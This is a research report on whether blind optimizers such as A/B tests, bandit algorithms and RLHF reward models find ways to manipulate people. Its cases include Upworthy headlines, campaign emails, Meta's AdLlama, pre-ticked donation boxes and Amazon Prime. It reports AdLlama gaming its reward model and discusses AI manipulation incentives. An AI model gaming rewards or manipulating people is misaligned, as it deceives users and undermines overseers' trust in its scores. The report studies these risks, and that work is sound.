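# Manipulation of people discovered by black-box optimization without psychological models

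## Trial and error on people: the terms and the question

A procedure that tries options on people, records their responses and keeps whatever scores best can end up misleading or trapping them, even if it contains no model of how minds work. The US media site Upworthy used this ordinary procedure in 32,487 experiments on its visitors between January 2013 and April 2015, which *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) collects and documents. Editors wrote several headlines for an article, software showed each visitor one at random, and a dashboard counted the clicks. The editors usually published the winner across the site, and neither they nor the software needed an explanation of why it won. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reprints one test of four headlines for the same story about a little girl and some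 cartoons. The vaguest headline, whose narrator knew which one the girl would pick and felt crushed anyway, drew clicks on 1.10% of views, compared with 0.66% for a headline that mentioned the cartoons.

### Searching without an explanation

Engineers use the term black-box optimization for improving a score by trying options and observing the results, with no account of why an option works. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual mathematical form. A function f assigns a number f(x) to each option x in a set X. The optimizer can evaluate f at any x, for a limited number of trials, but gets no other information about f, such as its gradient (the direction in which the score rises fastest). Random search, the simplest method, draws options at random and keeps the best. More elaborate methods fit a statistical curve to the scores so far and use it to choose the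 next trial.

Vizier is Google's service for black-box optimization, and by 2024 it had tuned more than 70 million objectives across the company, according to *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024). A major use is adjusting the settings of machine-learning models, which involves no human subjects. But Golovin and colleagues also describe automated tests of font sizes, thumbnail sizes and colours on Google's web pages, where the black box includes the people using the pages.

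The standard experiment on live users is the A/B test, which shows randomly chosen users different versions, called arms, and compares their responses. Bandit algorithms also shift traffic towards the leading arm while the test is still running. Someone has to choose the metric that decides the winner, and the results often contradict the designers' expectations. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were supposed to improve. Kohavi (2016) said in a talk that controlled experiments "tell you which variant won, not why". His example was James Lind's experiment on scurvy, which fills two pages of a 559-page treatise otherwise devoted to remedies such as bloodletting.

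Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. If the reward should reflect human judgement, asking a person about every action would take far too long, so developers collect a limited set of ratings and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate or respond to an output. They then train the system to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes these two steps as the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make language models produce answers that people approve of.

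A human model is any representation inside a system of how people think, judge or respond. It is explicit if designers built it in and implicit if it arose from training. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term this broadly, counting even a learned predictor of people's yes-or-no approval. A reward model is therefore a human model, although nobody wrote any psychology into it. A list of headlines with their click counts is hard to call a model of anything. The curve that Vizier fits to users' responses is a borderline case, because it predicts what people will do but contains nothing else about them.

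### How a score comes apart from what people want

A publisher counts clicks because a click usually indicates interest, and a chatbot developer collects ratings because a high rating usually indicates a good answer. Selecting hard for clicks or ratings makes them less reliable signs of interest or quality. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

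In an invented example, one article has three headlines, and someone can ask every reader afterwards how they felt about having clicked.

| Headline | Clicks per 1,000 views | Glad they clicked | Felt cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Lively | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Misleading | 18 | 4 | 14 |

If the test contains only the plain and the lively headline, a publisher who picks the one with more clicks picks the lively one, which is also better for readers. Once the misleading headline is added, the publisher picks that one by the same rule, although it is the worst of the three for readers. The misleading headline is an exploit, meaning an option that raises the measured response without giving people what the response should indicate. The publisher sees only the first column of numbers, in which the exploit looks like the best headline.

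*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) expresses the same idea as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure (clicks), G is the goal (readers who are glad) and ξ is the discrepancy between them (readers who feel cheated). How badly selection on M goes wrong depends on how extreme ξ can get. Suppose G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Then, on average, an option that scores 4 points above the mean is worth about 2 points more than the mean, and one that scores 6 above is worth about 3 more. The gain is only half what was measured, but the top-scoring option is still the best choice. If ξ instead has a thicker tail than G, a few rare options have enormous discrepancies. Those options fill the top of the ranking, where a higher M goes with a lower G, so searching harder makes the outcome worse.

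That result assumes that G and ξ are independent, which is rarely true of anything people do. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. When both G and ξ have thin tails, dependence between them does not change the character of the effect. When the goal is thin-tailed and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, the paper constructs an example in which overoptimization occurs. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on the tails of real human responses, which cannot be determined by mathematics alone. Click rates are lopsided. In the Upworthy tests that Robertson and colleagues analysed, the median headline drew clicks on 1.07% of views and the most successful on 14.89%. But these rates are values of M, so they don't show how much of the top end was interest and how much was discrepancy.

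It also matters how the measure fails. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- regressional: the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball;
- extremal: strong optimization reaches unusual options, for which the old correlation no longer holds;
- causal: the measure and the goal share a cause, so that pushing up the measure leaves the goal where it was;
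- adversarial: the system under selection actively works on the measure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal mechanism with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. The adversarial mechanism seems to need a system that understands what it is working on, but the other three need only a search and an imperfect score.

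A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked more useful next to the bad results. Query share and revenue per search were among Bing's top long-term goals at the time. An optimizer scored on queries or revenue over the length of that experiment would have kept the bug. Kohavi and colleagues recommend counting sessions per user instead, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

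### Manipulation without a manipulator

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be intentional. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) restricts the word to influence that "deliberately" circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common expert definition of manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

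A definition that depends on intention would rule out manipulation by a search procedure before anyone had looked at the evidence. This report's working definition of manipulation is therefore influence that works in a way the person would object to if they saw it. The misleading headline in the table qualifies. The Bing bug probably does too, since few people would be happy to learn that they clicked on ads because a bug had made the ordinary results worse.

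Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation by four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), and a blind optimizer can meet most of them. In their informal sense, an incentive exists when a behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. Any optimizer scored on human responses therefore has an incentive to manipulate if some manipulative option would raise the score. They add that an incentive is not enough, because a system with little data or training may never act on it. This caveat is especially important for blind search, which may never try the manipulative option even when it is available.

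An optimizer can harm people without understanding them, because harm depends on what happens to the person. It is hard to decide what to compare the outcome with, because people's beliefs and preferences change anyway and some influence that bypasses reflection does good. For example, changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. A blind optimizer can easily meet this condition too, as even its designers may not know why the winning option wins. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a precondition of manipulation. In their view, someone who sees the influence is open to persuasion if they accept it and faces coercion if they don't. The philosopher Michael Klenk disagrees, arguing in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation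 is sometimes overt. The working definition follows Klenk's view, because a customer stuck in a subscription can see exactly how the cancellation page keeps them from leaving and still object to it.

The remaining part of the definition is intent, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to a system that "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects an objective. Random search doesn't reason or plan in this way. It also fails a stricter test by Ashton, one of the co-authors, which requires the system to foresee that its action will cause the result. Carroll and colleagues include intent because without it, a system that found a harmful trick once by chance while exploring would count as a manipulator.

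During a test, the misleading headline is one accident among several, but after selection everyone sees it because it raised clicks. This is the consistent pattern that the intent criterion is meant to identify, though no planning produced it. Carroll and colleagues also discuss a looser standard, due to Kenton and colleagues, which a system meets if it would have behaved differently had its actions affected the world differently. A headline test arguably meets it, since different clicks would have produced a different winner. So a blind optimizer can fully meet the criteria of incentive, covertness and harm, but can meet that of intent only on a generous reading. The working definition excludes accidents by applying only to the options a search keeps, not to its individual trials.

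Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, offers a rival account that also doesn't require intention. Influence is manipulative if it serves a goal and the means are not chosen with the aim of showing people reasons. YouTube's "watch next" recommendations qualify because the system optimizes for a result regardless of whether a video gives the viewer any reason to watch it. But every headline chosen purely by click count would also be manipulative, including an accurate one that won because the story was interesting. Klenk acknowledges that avoiding an overly broad category remains a challenge. A test based on what the person would object to excludes the accurate headline, but somebody has to answer that hypothetical question. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how they want a system to affect them, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of the change. If nobody has asked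 them, whether the influence was manipulative remains open to dispute.

### The proposal at stake and five questions

The cases bear on a proposal in AI safety. Kumar and Garrabrant want researchers to put more effort into advanced AI that works without human models, partly because they think a system that knows little about people should be worse at fooling them. If searches with no human model regularly find exploits, leaving such models out protects people less than it seems to. But much of the proposal still holds if the searches succeed only after enormous numbers of human responses, or only by building an implicit human model, because developers could limit the responses or watch for the model.

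Evidence on this comes from systems as unlike each other as a website and a simulated robot, so the same five questions go to each:

1. What did the optimizer search over?
2. Which human response served as the score?
3. What did the search find?
4. Where did any knowledge of psychology sit: in the algorithm, with the designers, or nowhere?
5. How many human responses did it take?

The fourth is the easiest to get wrong. Upworthy commonly required its editors to propose 25 headlines per story and tested only the most promising. A headline that plays on curiosity may therefore come more from an editor's instincts than from click counts.

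Golovin and colleagues give a harmless example, in which Vizier searched for good chocolate chip cookie recipes. It could adjust 14 parameters, ranging from butter and baking time to cayenne, and recipes were scored by surveying people who ate the cookies in Google's cafes. Tasters rated the recipes from the later rounds extremely well. Vizier had no built-in theory of taste, though the engineers had chosen the ingredients and the head chefs could alter a recipe if they strongly believed they had to. Golovin and colleagues don't report how many survey responses they collected, but the cookies were served about twice a week for several weeks, which suggests between ten and twenty rounds of tasting.

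## Headlines and advertisements chosen by clicks

According to Matias and colleagues, who interviewed seven current and former Upworthy employees, a writer began each test by looking online for material that seemed likely to spread if someone promoted it better. Writers and editors then made several packages for it, each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short description. When a visitor requested a page, the software placed a randomly chosen package on it, sometimes so far down that the visitor never reached it. The site ran only one test at a time.

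The editors' dashboard showed click counts and a figure labelled "significance", which compared a package's clicks with those of earlier packages on the same pages. This figure did not measure statistical significance, and engineers kept changing its formula. Editors ended a test when they felt they had seen enough. If the result disappointed them, they could change the packages and test again.

The archive's 32,487 tests contain 150,817 arms, 538,272,878 impressions (times a browser received a package) and 8,182,674 clicks. The average arm therefore had about 3,570 impressions and 54 clicks, few enough for chance to decide many close tests.

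In 2024 Matias reported possible faults in 22% of the archive's tests, all of them run between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. Another researcher had noticed that the arms of some tests had suspiciously unequal numbers of visitors. The most likely cause is a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have stored a page with one package on it and sent that copy to every visitor until it expired, so the packages were shown one after another instead of at the same time. One package could then beat another merely because different people were online when it was shown. Seven research teams that had published findings about cause and effect from the archive repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

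### Which headlines won

Two of those teams studied the wording of the headlines. Robertson and colleagues used a small part of the archive to settle their hypotheses and methods before they received the rest, so they could not fit the hypotheses to the results. Their main analysis covered 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and estimated how the counts affected clicks, allowing for differences between stories. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so at the average rate of 1.39%, one more negative word would add about 32 clicks per 100,000 views.

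Sad words raised clicks and joyful words lowered them, as the researchers had predicted. Fearful words lowered the click rate and angry words had no clear effect, although the researchers had expected both to attract clicks because earlier research suggested that fear and anger grab attention. Upworthy branded itself as a positive news outlet, and its headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, so its writers evidently weren't following the pattern in their own results very closely.

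Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair written for the same story and shown with the same image. Headlines won more often if they were longer or contained negative words, "a" or "an", or pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they". Headlines with "we" or "our" lost more often. Positive words made no significant difference, unlike in the other study.

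All these effects are small. Gligorić and colleagues estimate that a headline with a negative word beats an otherwise identical one about 54% of the time. A statistical model that used all eleven of their language features picked the winner in 54.4% of new pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Its accuracy was highest, at 58.3%, among pairs with large gaps in clicks. Features this simple may miss much of what makes a headline work, but they don't predict winners well enough to have replaced the tests.

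Upworthy grew very quickly with this method. By the end of 2013, Facebook users were sharing its articles more often than those of all mainstream US media combined, according to Matias and colleagues. Other publishers copied the style. In March 2015, co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and promised to change. In 2016, Facebook adjusted its ranking algorithms to show less content in the styles associated with Upworthy.

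By then the style may already have been losing its effect. Robertson and colleagues found that click rates fell over the life of the site, which suggests that the headlines worked best while they were new to readers. Headline testing continued and spread to traditional newspapers. *The Washington Post* ran 8,972 headline experiments between March 2021 and December 2022. *Reading dies in complexity*, which analyses them, found that readers preferred simpler writing, a result few readers would object to.

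### Fundraising e-mails

Political campaigns run the same kind of test to raise donations. The public broadcaster WFSU (2015) reported that Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign tested 12 to 18 versions of nearly every e-mail on part of its mailing list before the full send. The campaign raised about $500 million by e-mail.

*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) examines more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 campaigns and organizations sent during the 2020 US election cycle. The researchers measured how often senders used six tactics to get people to open an email. Three of the tactics deceive recipients through the email interface, for example by formatting the "from" field so that a new message looks like part of an ongoing conversation. The median active sender used these 5% of the time. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, play on curiosity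 or pressure people to open the message, and the median active sender used them 37% of the time. Emails collected at different locations in the US also showed that senders refined their tactics through A/B testing.

The fake conversation fully qualifies as an exploit. Opening an e-mail usually indicates some interest in it, but here the recipient may only have mistaken it for something else. The mistake can also cost the recipient money, since the message may go on to make false claims about matching donations. However, somebody on the campaign's staff had to think of faking a conversation. A test could only measure how well the trick worked and give the campaign a reason to keep using it.

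### Letting an algorithm run the test

Upworthy's editors decided by eye when to stop a test and which package to publish. A multi-armed bandit algorithm automates both decisions. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler with several machines has to divide the coins between trying unfamiliar ones and playing the one that has paid best so far.

Thompson sampling, a widely used bandit algorithm, keeps a curve of plausible click rates for each headline. If all rates are assumed equally likely at the start, then after s clicks in n views the curve is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. Its mean is (1 + s)/(2 + n), and it narrows as views accumulate. For each new visitor, the algorithm draws one random rate from each curve and shows the headline with the highest draw. A headline with a long, poor record is rarely shown, but one with a short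 record still has a chance because its curve is wide.

In the earlier example with invented plain, lively and misleading headlines, the algorithm might first show each headline to 1,000 visitors, then calculate how to divide the next 3,000 among them.

| Headline | Clicks in first 1,000 views | Estimated click rate | Chance of being the most clickable | Views out of the next 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
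| Plain | 10 | 1.10% | 5% | 150 |
| Lively | 12 | 1.30% | 13% | 390 |
| Misleading | 18 | 1.90% | 82% | 2,460 |

If people keep clicking at the same rates, the misleading headline gets about 44 more clicks in the second batch, the lively one 5 and the plain one 1 or 2. The chance that the misleading headline is the most clickable then rises to nearly 90%, and so its share of the traffic also rises. After a few more batches, the algorithm shows almost nothing else.

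A bandit algorithm appeals to publishers because a test that shows three headlines equally often spends two-thirds of its views on headlines that will lose. But the algorithm uses only each headline's views and clicks, so it doesn't account for readers who feel cheated. In the invented example, the three headlines leave 1, 2 and 14 readers per 1,000 views feeling cheated. Dividing all 6,000 views equally would leave about 34 readers feeling cheated, while the bandit leaves about 52.

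### Advertisements written to win clicks

Language models now write many of the options that a bandit chooses among. Meta, the owner of Facebook, offers advertisers a tool in which a language model suggests variations of their ad text, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Meta first trained the model to imitate curated rewrites that followed instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a later version that Meta trained on clicks.

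The engineers started from records of advertisers who had run several human-written texts for the same ad. They used these records to make about 7 million pairs in which only the main text differed, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They trained a reward model on the pairs and used its scores for reinforcement learning. On pairs not used in training, the reward model identified the more clickable text only about 57% of the time.

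Between 16 February and 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained by imitation. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. They also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so part of the gain may come from the system having more versions to choose from.

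During training, AdLlama learned to exploit the reward model. After a certain point, the predicted scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The model also tended to write too much, so the engineers penalized length. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to decide which version of the model to keep. Jiang and colleagues can't say whether real users would have clicked on the repetitive or irrelevant ads, because the model learned only from old records, not from responses to its own ads. They suggest using those responses in later rounds of training, which would let the system try new kinds of ad.

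*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system at Meta that does search among machine-written ads by testing them on users. A language model first writes five variants of a human-written ad, and a model trained on the same advertiser's past A/B tests ranks them. The language model is given the ranking and writes five more, and the ranking model then ranks all ten. After the system has repeated this many times, people review the top variants, and the system tests the ones that pass on users with Thompson sampling.

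The main experiment compared 40 machine-refined texts with 10 human ones. The best machine-refined text drew 45.1% more engagement than the best human text, and machine-refined texts took the top six places. In two further experiments, the lead was 46.7% and 36.2%. The text the ranking model rated highest finished 43rd out of 50, so the model's predictions could not have picked the winner. They did help to select good texts for the experiment, since the 30 texts ranked highest by the model included five of the six that outperformed every human text.

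The machine-refined texts also had an advantage in numbers, since there were 40 of them. If both kinds of text had been equally good, the top six would still all have been machine-refined about one time in four. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of testing many candidates than for the language model's ability to write good copy.

At the Chinese search company Baidu, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained an ad-writing model on predicted conversions, meaning cases in which someone clicks and then does what the advertiser wants. In live use it raised the conversion rate by 9.19%. The reward also penalizes exaggerated or misleading claims, evidently because the engineers did not trust conversions alone to keep the ads honest. Another penalty discourages stock phrases, because models trained this way tend to fall back on a few high-scoring expressions.

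Choosing text by clicks doesn't always lower its quality. *Interactor* (2026) describes a system that writes descriptions for search ads, tested on more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million impressions. Advertising revenue rose 0.74%, and the share of descriptions that human evaluators gave the top grade rose 7 percentage points. The system has served the search engine's main traffic since late May 2026.

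### Whether clicks amount to manipulation

One objection to calling these cases manipulation is that a click is trivial, since a reader who dislikes the article can close it and lose only a few seconds. Negative words also aren't deceptive in themselves, because some news is bad. In one Upworthy test that Robertson and colleagues reprint, a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss drew clicks on 0.92% of views. A headline for the same story that asked people who support the troops to sacrifice 12 minutes drew clicks on 0.21%. The first headline was more upsetting, but it also told readers more about the story.

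Click counts alone can't show how many winning headlines were exploits, and Robertson and colleagues warn that a preference for negative headlines does not mean that readers felt worse. Counting every Upworthy winner as manipulation would therefore be wrong. A headline that hides the point of a story to make people click is more plausibly manipulative, although some readers enjoy the suspense. The e-mail made to look like part of an ongoing conversation is clearly manipulative, because it works only on people who don't see what the sender is doing.

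Another objection is that the writers supplied the psychology, and the tests only chose among tricks that people already knew. This is largely true of Upworthy. Staff wrote every headline, decided which ones to test and sometimes overruled the result. The site attracted 80 million visitors in November 2013, midway through a period when its tests were probably not randomizing properly. Showing packages in turn would still have given editors some information, but the timing suggests that the writing mattered at least as much as the testing.

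However, the writers drafted up to 25 headlines and tested the best of them because they did not know which would get the most clicks. Researchers who knew the psychological literature were wrong about fear and found no support for their prediction about anger. The people involved learned from the clicks which headlines worked, but not why.

In the advertising systems, much of the psychology may now be in the software. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, much of it meant to persuade, and AdLlama's reward model and the ranking model of Lee and colleagues are also models of people. These systems are therefore poor evidence of what a search can do without such a model. The bandit has no model of people, but someone has to write a fake conversation before the bandit can find that it gets e-mails opened.

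## Pre-ticked boxes and subscriptions that are hard to cancel

Companies test sign-up pages the same way they test headlines, but someone who clicks the wrong button at a checkout may pay every month for years, rather than lose a few seconds to a bad headline. Designers call an interface a dark pattern if it leads users into choices they did not intend or would not otherwise make. The London designer Harry Brignull coined the term.

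A routine test can produce a dark pattern even if nobody sets out to deceive. Suppose an online shop sells a delivery subscription and shows two versions of its offer to 1,000 visitors each. On one page the button reads "Start free trial, then $12 a month", and 40 people sign up. On the other, a designer has shortened the text to "Get free delivery" because it looks tidier, and 60 people sign up. Only 35 of them know they have subscribed, and the other 25 think they have chosen a delivery option. The shop compares only the number of sign-ups, so it adopts the vague page.

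Subtracting refunds from the score might not help. The vague page would lose only if more than 20 of the 25 confused customers noticed the charge and asked for refunds. Once the vague page is standard, anyone who wants to put the price back on the button has to ask the shop to give up a third of its sign-ups.

Shops misled customers long before there were websites, for example with false closing-down sales. From the 1970s, psychologists catalogued predictable errors in people's decisions, and governments later used this research to steer people towards choices that officials thought good for them. Internet start-ups formed growth teams that combined programming, design and marketing to win users quickly. In 1996 the e-mail service Hotmail began adding an advertisement for itself to every message its users sent. When growth slowed, these teams turned to getting more money from existing users.

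The teams took general principles from psychology and worked out the details with A/B tests. Shoppers hurry when an offer is about to expire, but a designer can't work out from theory how many minutes a fake countdown should show to make them hurry without panicking. A/B testing can also lead a team to adopt a deceptive design without intending to deceive anyone. If a search engine shrinks the label on its advertisements, more people may click on them by mistake, and a team that counts only clicks will keep the smaller label. Google once made its advertisements harder to distinguish from ordinary results, then reversed the change after a backlash.

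### The donation boxes of 2020

In the summer of 2020, several Republican campaigns in the US had a pre-ticked box on their donation pages that turned a single gift into a monthly one unless the donor unticked it. In September and October, about half of the large campaigns changed the box to repeat the payment every week until election day. Posner, Simonov and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the weekly box in *Dark defaults*, using 14.8 million donations by 2.6 million people.

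The researchers studied 16 large campaigns, eight of which introduced the weekly box. WinRed, which processed the donations, had to report each one to the Federal Election Commission with the donor's name and address, so the researchers could identify chains of weekly payments from the same person. They used archived copies of the campaigns' websites to work out when each of the eight had added the box.

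Comparing donations before and after the change would not be enough, because people give more as an election approaches. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in campaigns that added the box with the change over the same days in campaigns that did not. The design is "staggered" because the campaigns added the box on different dates. In its simplest form, the model is

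Y = a + b + βW + e

where Y is the outcome for one campaign on one day, such as the share of donations that start a weekly chain. The term a is that campaign's usual level, b is whatever affected all campaigns on that day, and e is random variation. W is 1 if the campaign had the weekly box on that day and 0 if it did not, so β is the effect of the box. The estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. It held up when the researchers used other estimators and when they allowed for each candidate's chance of winning.

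In the campaigns that added the box, the share of donations that started a series of weekly donations rose from 2.8% in the week before to 10.1% in the week after. These campaigns received $63.3 million in weekly payments. Posner and colleagues attribute $43.5 million of that to the box, nearly 11% of everything the eight campaigns raised while it was in place. Donors did not offset the extra payments by giving less in other ways.

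The researchers could not ask donors what they had meant to do, but refunds suggest that some had not meant to give weekly. The box led to an extra $2.9 million in refunds of weekly payments and had no detectable effect on refunds of other donations. If donors had become less happy with the campaigns, refunds of both kinds should have risen. In a pilot laboratory experiment, about half of the people shown a similar box did not notice that it had made them buy something.

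But refunds came to only about one dollar in 15 of the money the box brought in. Some donors may have been content to give weekly, while others may never have noticed or known they could get a refund. The data do not distinguish these groups, so the $43.5 million measures the effect of the default, not how much people gave by accident.

The box had a stronger effect on people who gave less than $200 over the election cycle than on larger donors. It kept working on people who had never started a series of weekly donations. Among those who had, the effect shrank, and by the fourth week the researchers could no longer detect it. People evidently learned to look for the box, but usually after missing it once.

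SBS's *How Donald Trump steered supporters into unwittingly donating millions of dollars*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, describes how Trump's campaign added pre-ticked boxes to its donation page. From about March 2020, the page had a ticked box for monthly giving. In June, the campaign and the Republican National Committee experimented with a second ticked box that added a further donation, which staff called a "money bomb". They tried it in the run-up to Trump's birthday on 14 June, and that day brought in more online donations than any before it. Both boxes stayed for the rest of the campaign.

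The campaign then made the statement about weekly withdrawals harder to read by taking it out of bold type and moving it below other text in bold. By October, a donor sometimes had to read nine lines of bold text before reaching it. One donor, a 63-year-old man in hospice care who lived on less than $1,000 a month, gave $500 and lost $3,000 in under 30 days.

Before the June test, Trump's refund rate was 2.18% and his opponent Joe Biden's was 2.17%. From then until the end of the year, Trump's was 12.29% and Biden's was 2.24%. WinRed replied that it e-mailed every donor before a repeat payment and made refunds easy. A Trump spokesman pointed out that donors had formally disputed fewer than 1% of transactions with their card companies.

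This is good evidence that the campaign experimented, but poor evidence that it found the trick by blind search. The known test coincided with Trump's birthday, which could have raised donations on its own, and there is no public record of a randomized comparison. It is also unclear whether the campaign tested the changes in wording or just assumed they would work. Marketers had long used pre-ticked boxes to sell magazine subscriptions, and ActBlue, the Democrats' donation platform, had used them for repeat donations years earlier.

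A campaign needs its money before election day, and a donation that it refunded in December had still paid for advertising in October. Adding refunds to the metric would therefore have made little difference to the campaign.

### Amazon Prime

Amazon's own tests are better documented because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, sued the company over its Prime subscription. Prime offers fast delivery and video streaming for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. Most of the detail comes from allegations in the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), and the public version blacks out the test results. The case settled before a jury could decide which allegations were true.

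The FTC alleges that Amazon judged its Prime division by the number of subscribers, and that the division regularly tested new designs for the pages where shoppers could join. On one page in 2018, a large orange button offered free two-day shipping. Pressing it started a trial of Prime, which turned into a paid subscription unless the customer cancelled. To refuse, the shopper had to find a less conspicuous link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price was in small print at the bottom.

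In 2018, according to the complaint, Amazon ran an internal project to test clearer wording on a small share of US customers. It mentioned a 30-day free trial on the button, labelled the link just "No Thanks", and stated the price and automatic renewal outside the small print. Sign-ups fell. Executives met that September to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones, and the Prime division ended the project. In June 2019 a senior executive allegedly told the division to improve the pages only as far as it could without reducing sign-ups.

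The division introduced clearer pages across the US in September 2020. The FTC alleges that subscriptions fell as predicted, that by November Prime was set to miss its financial goals, and that executives then restored the old pages. According to the complaint, Amazon experimented with clearer sign-up four times between 2018 and 2021 and undid the changes each time. The complaint's detailed account fits this pattern less neatly, with a test in 2018, a veto in 2019, a launch and reversal in 2020, and changes in 2021 that Amazon made under pressure from regulators.

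At the trial in September 2025, an FTC lawyer told the jury that Amazon had withdrawn clearer sign-up pages because fewer people joined (Transport Topics, *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*). Amazon argued that the FTC was misinterpreting the company's internal documents (Claims Journal, *Amazon Heads into FTC Jury Trial Over Prime Cancellation Claims*, 2025). It also said that confusion among a small percentage of customers did not prove it had broken the law (PBS, *A jury will look at whether Amazon tricked customers into joining Prime*).

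A fall in sign-ups doesn't prove that the lost customers had been confused, since some people may be attracted by an offer and lose interest when they see the price. But Amazon surveyed customers who cancelled, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) notes that many of them had joined unintentionally. One internal document called such enrolments "an unspoken cancer" that the company needed to correct. But several employees testified that only a small number of customers had joined by mistake.

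The FTC alleges that a customer could join Amazon Prime with one or two clicks, but that from 2016 to 2023 cancelling online took at least six clicks across four pages with 15 options. Amazon called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. Each page offered ways to keep the membership, and the button marked "End Membership" only led to the next page. The FTC also alleges that Amazon measured Iliad's success by how many cancellations it prevented.

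That score is the same whether a customer changed their mind, gave up, or thought they had finished. According to the court's order, the FTC had evidence that many people who entered Iliad without cancelling left without pressing any button to keep their membership and used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. Amazon had evidence that customers could easily find and complete the process, and that it was similar to those of other subscription services.

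The judge left that dispute to the jury, along with the questions of whether Amazon had disclosed the terms clearly and obtained informed consent. But he ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before telling them the terms of Prime.

Days after the trial began, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. The FTC said unwanted enrolment or obstructed cancellation had affected about 35 million customers. Amazon must provide a clear button for declining Prime and let customers cancel as easily as they joined. It admitted no wrongdoing and said it only had to keep its existing processes, according to Ho (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*.

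### Experiments on dark patterns

Neither case includes a published experiment that randomly assigned people to a confusing page to isolate its effect. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran such an experiment in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), with about 2,000 American adults. After a survey about privacy, they offered each participant an identity theft protection plan with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which recommended accepting and made those who wanted to decline click through further options. A third group saw an aggressive version, which also made them sit through several screens of information and answer a confusingly worded question.

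Among people given a plain choice, 11.3% accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% of those who saw the mild version and 41.9% of those who saw the aggressive one. The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one caused no comparable backlash. Less educated participants were especially susceptible to the mild version.

A company that scored its pages on sign-ups alone would choose the aggressive version. One that also counted complaints might choose the mild version, which more than doubled acceptance without annoying people much. By a standard calculation, a test with only about 115 people per version would detect a gap as large as the one between the plain and mild pages four times out of five. But Luguri and Strahilevitz designed the pages themselves from known techniques, so their experiment measures how well such tricks work, not whether a search would find them.

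### Rules on deceptive design

The FTC brought the Amazon case partly under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The act applies to online sales where the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay, as when a subscription renews automatically. The seller must disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A later FTC rule would have required cancelling to be as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 2025. The Federal Election Commission unanimously asked Congress to ban pre-ticked boxes for political donations.

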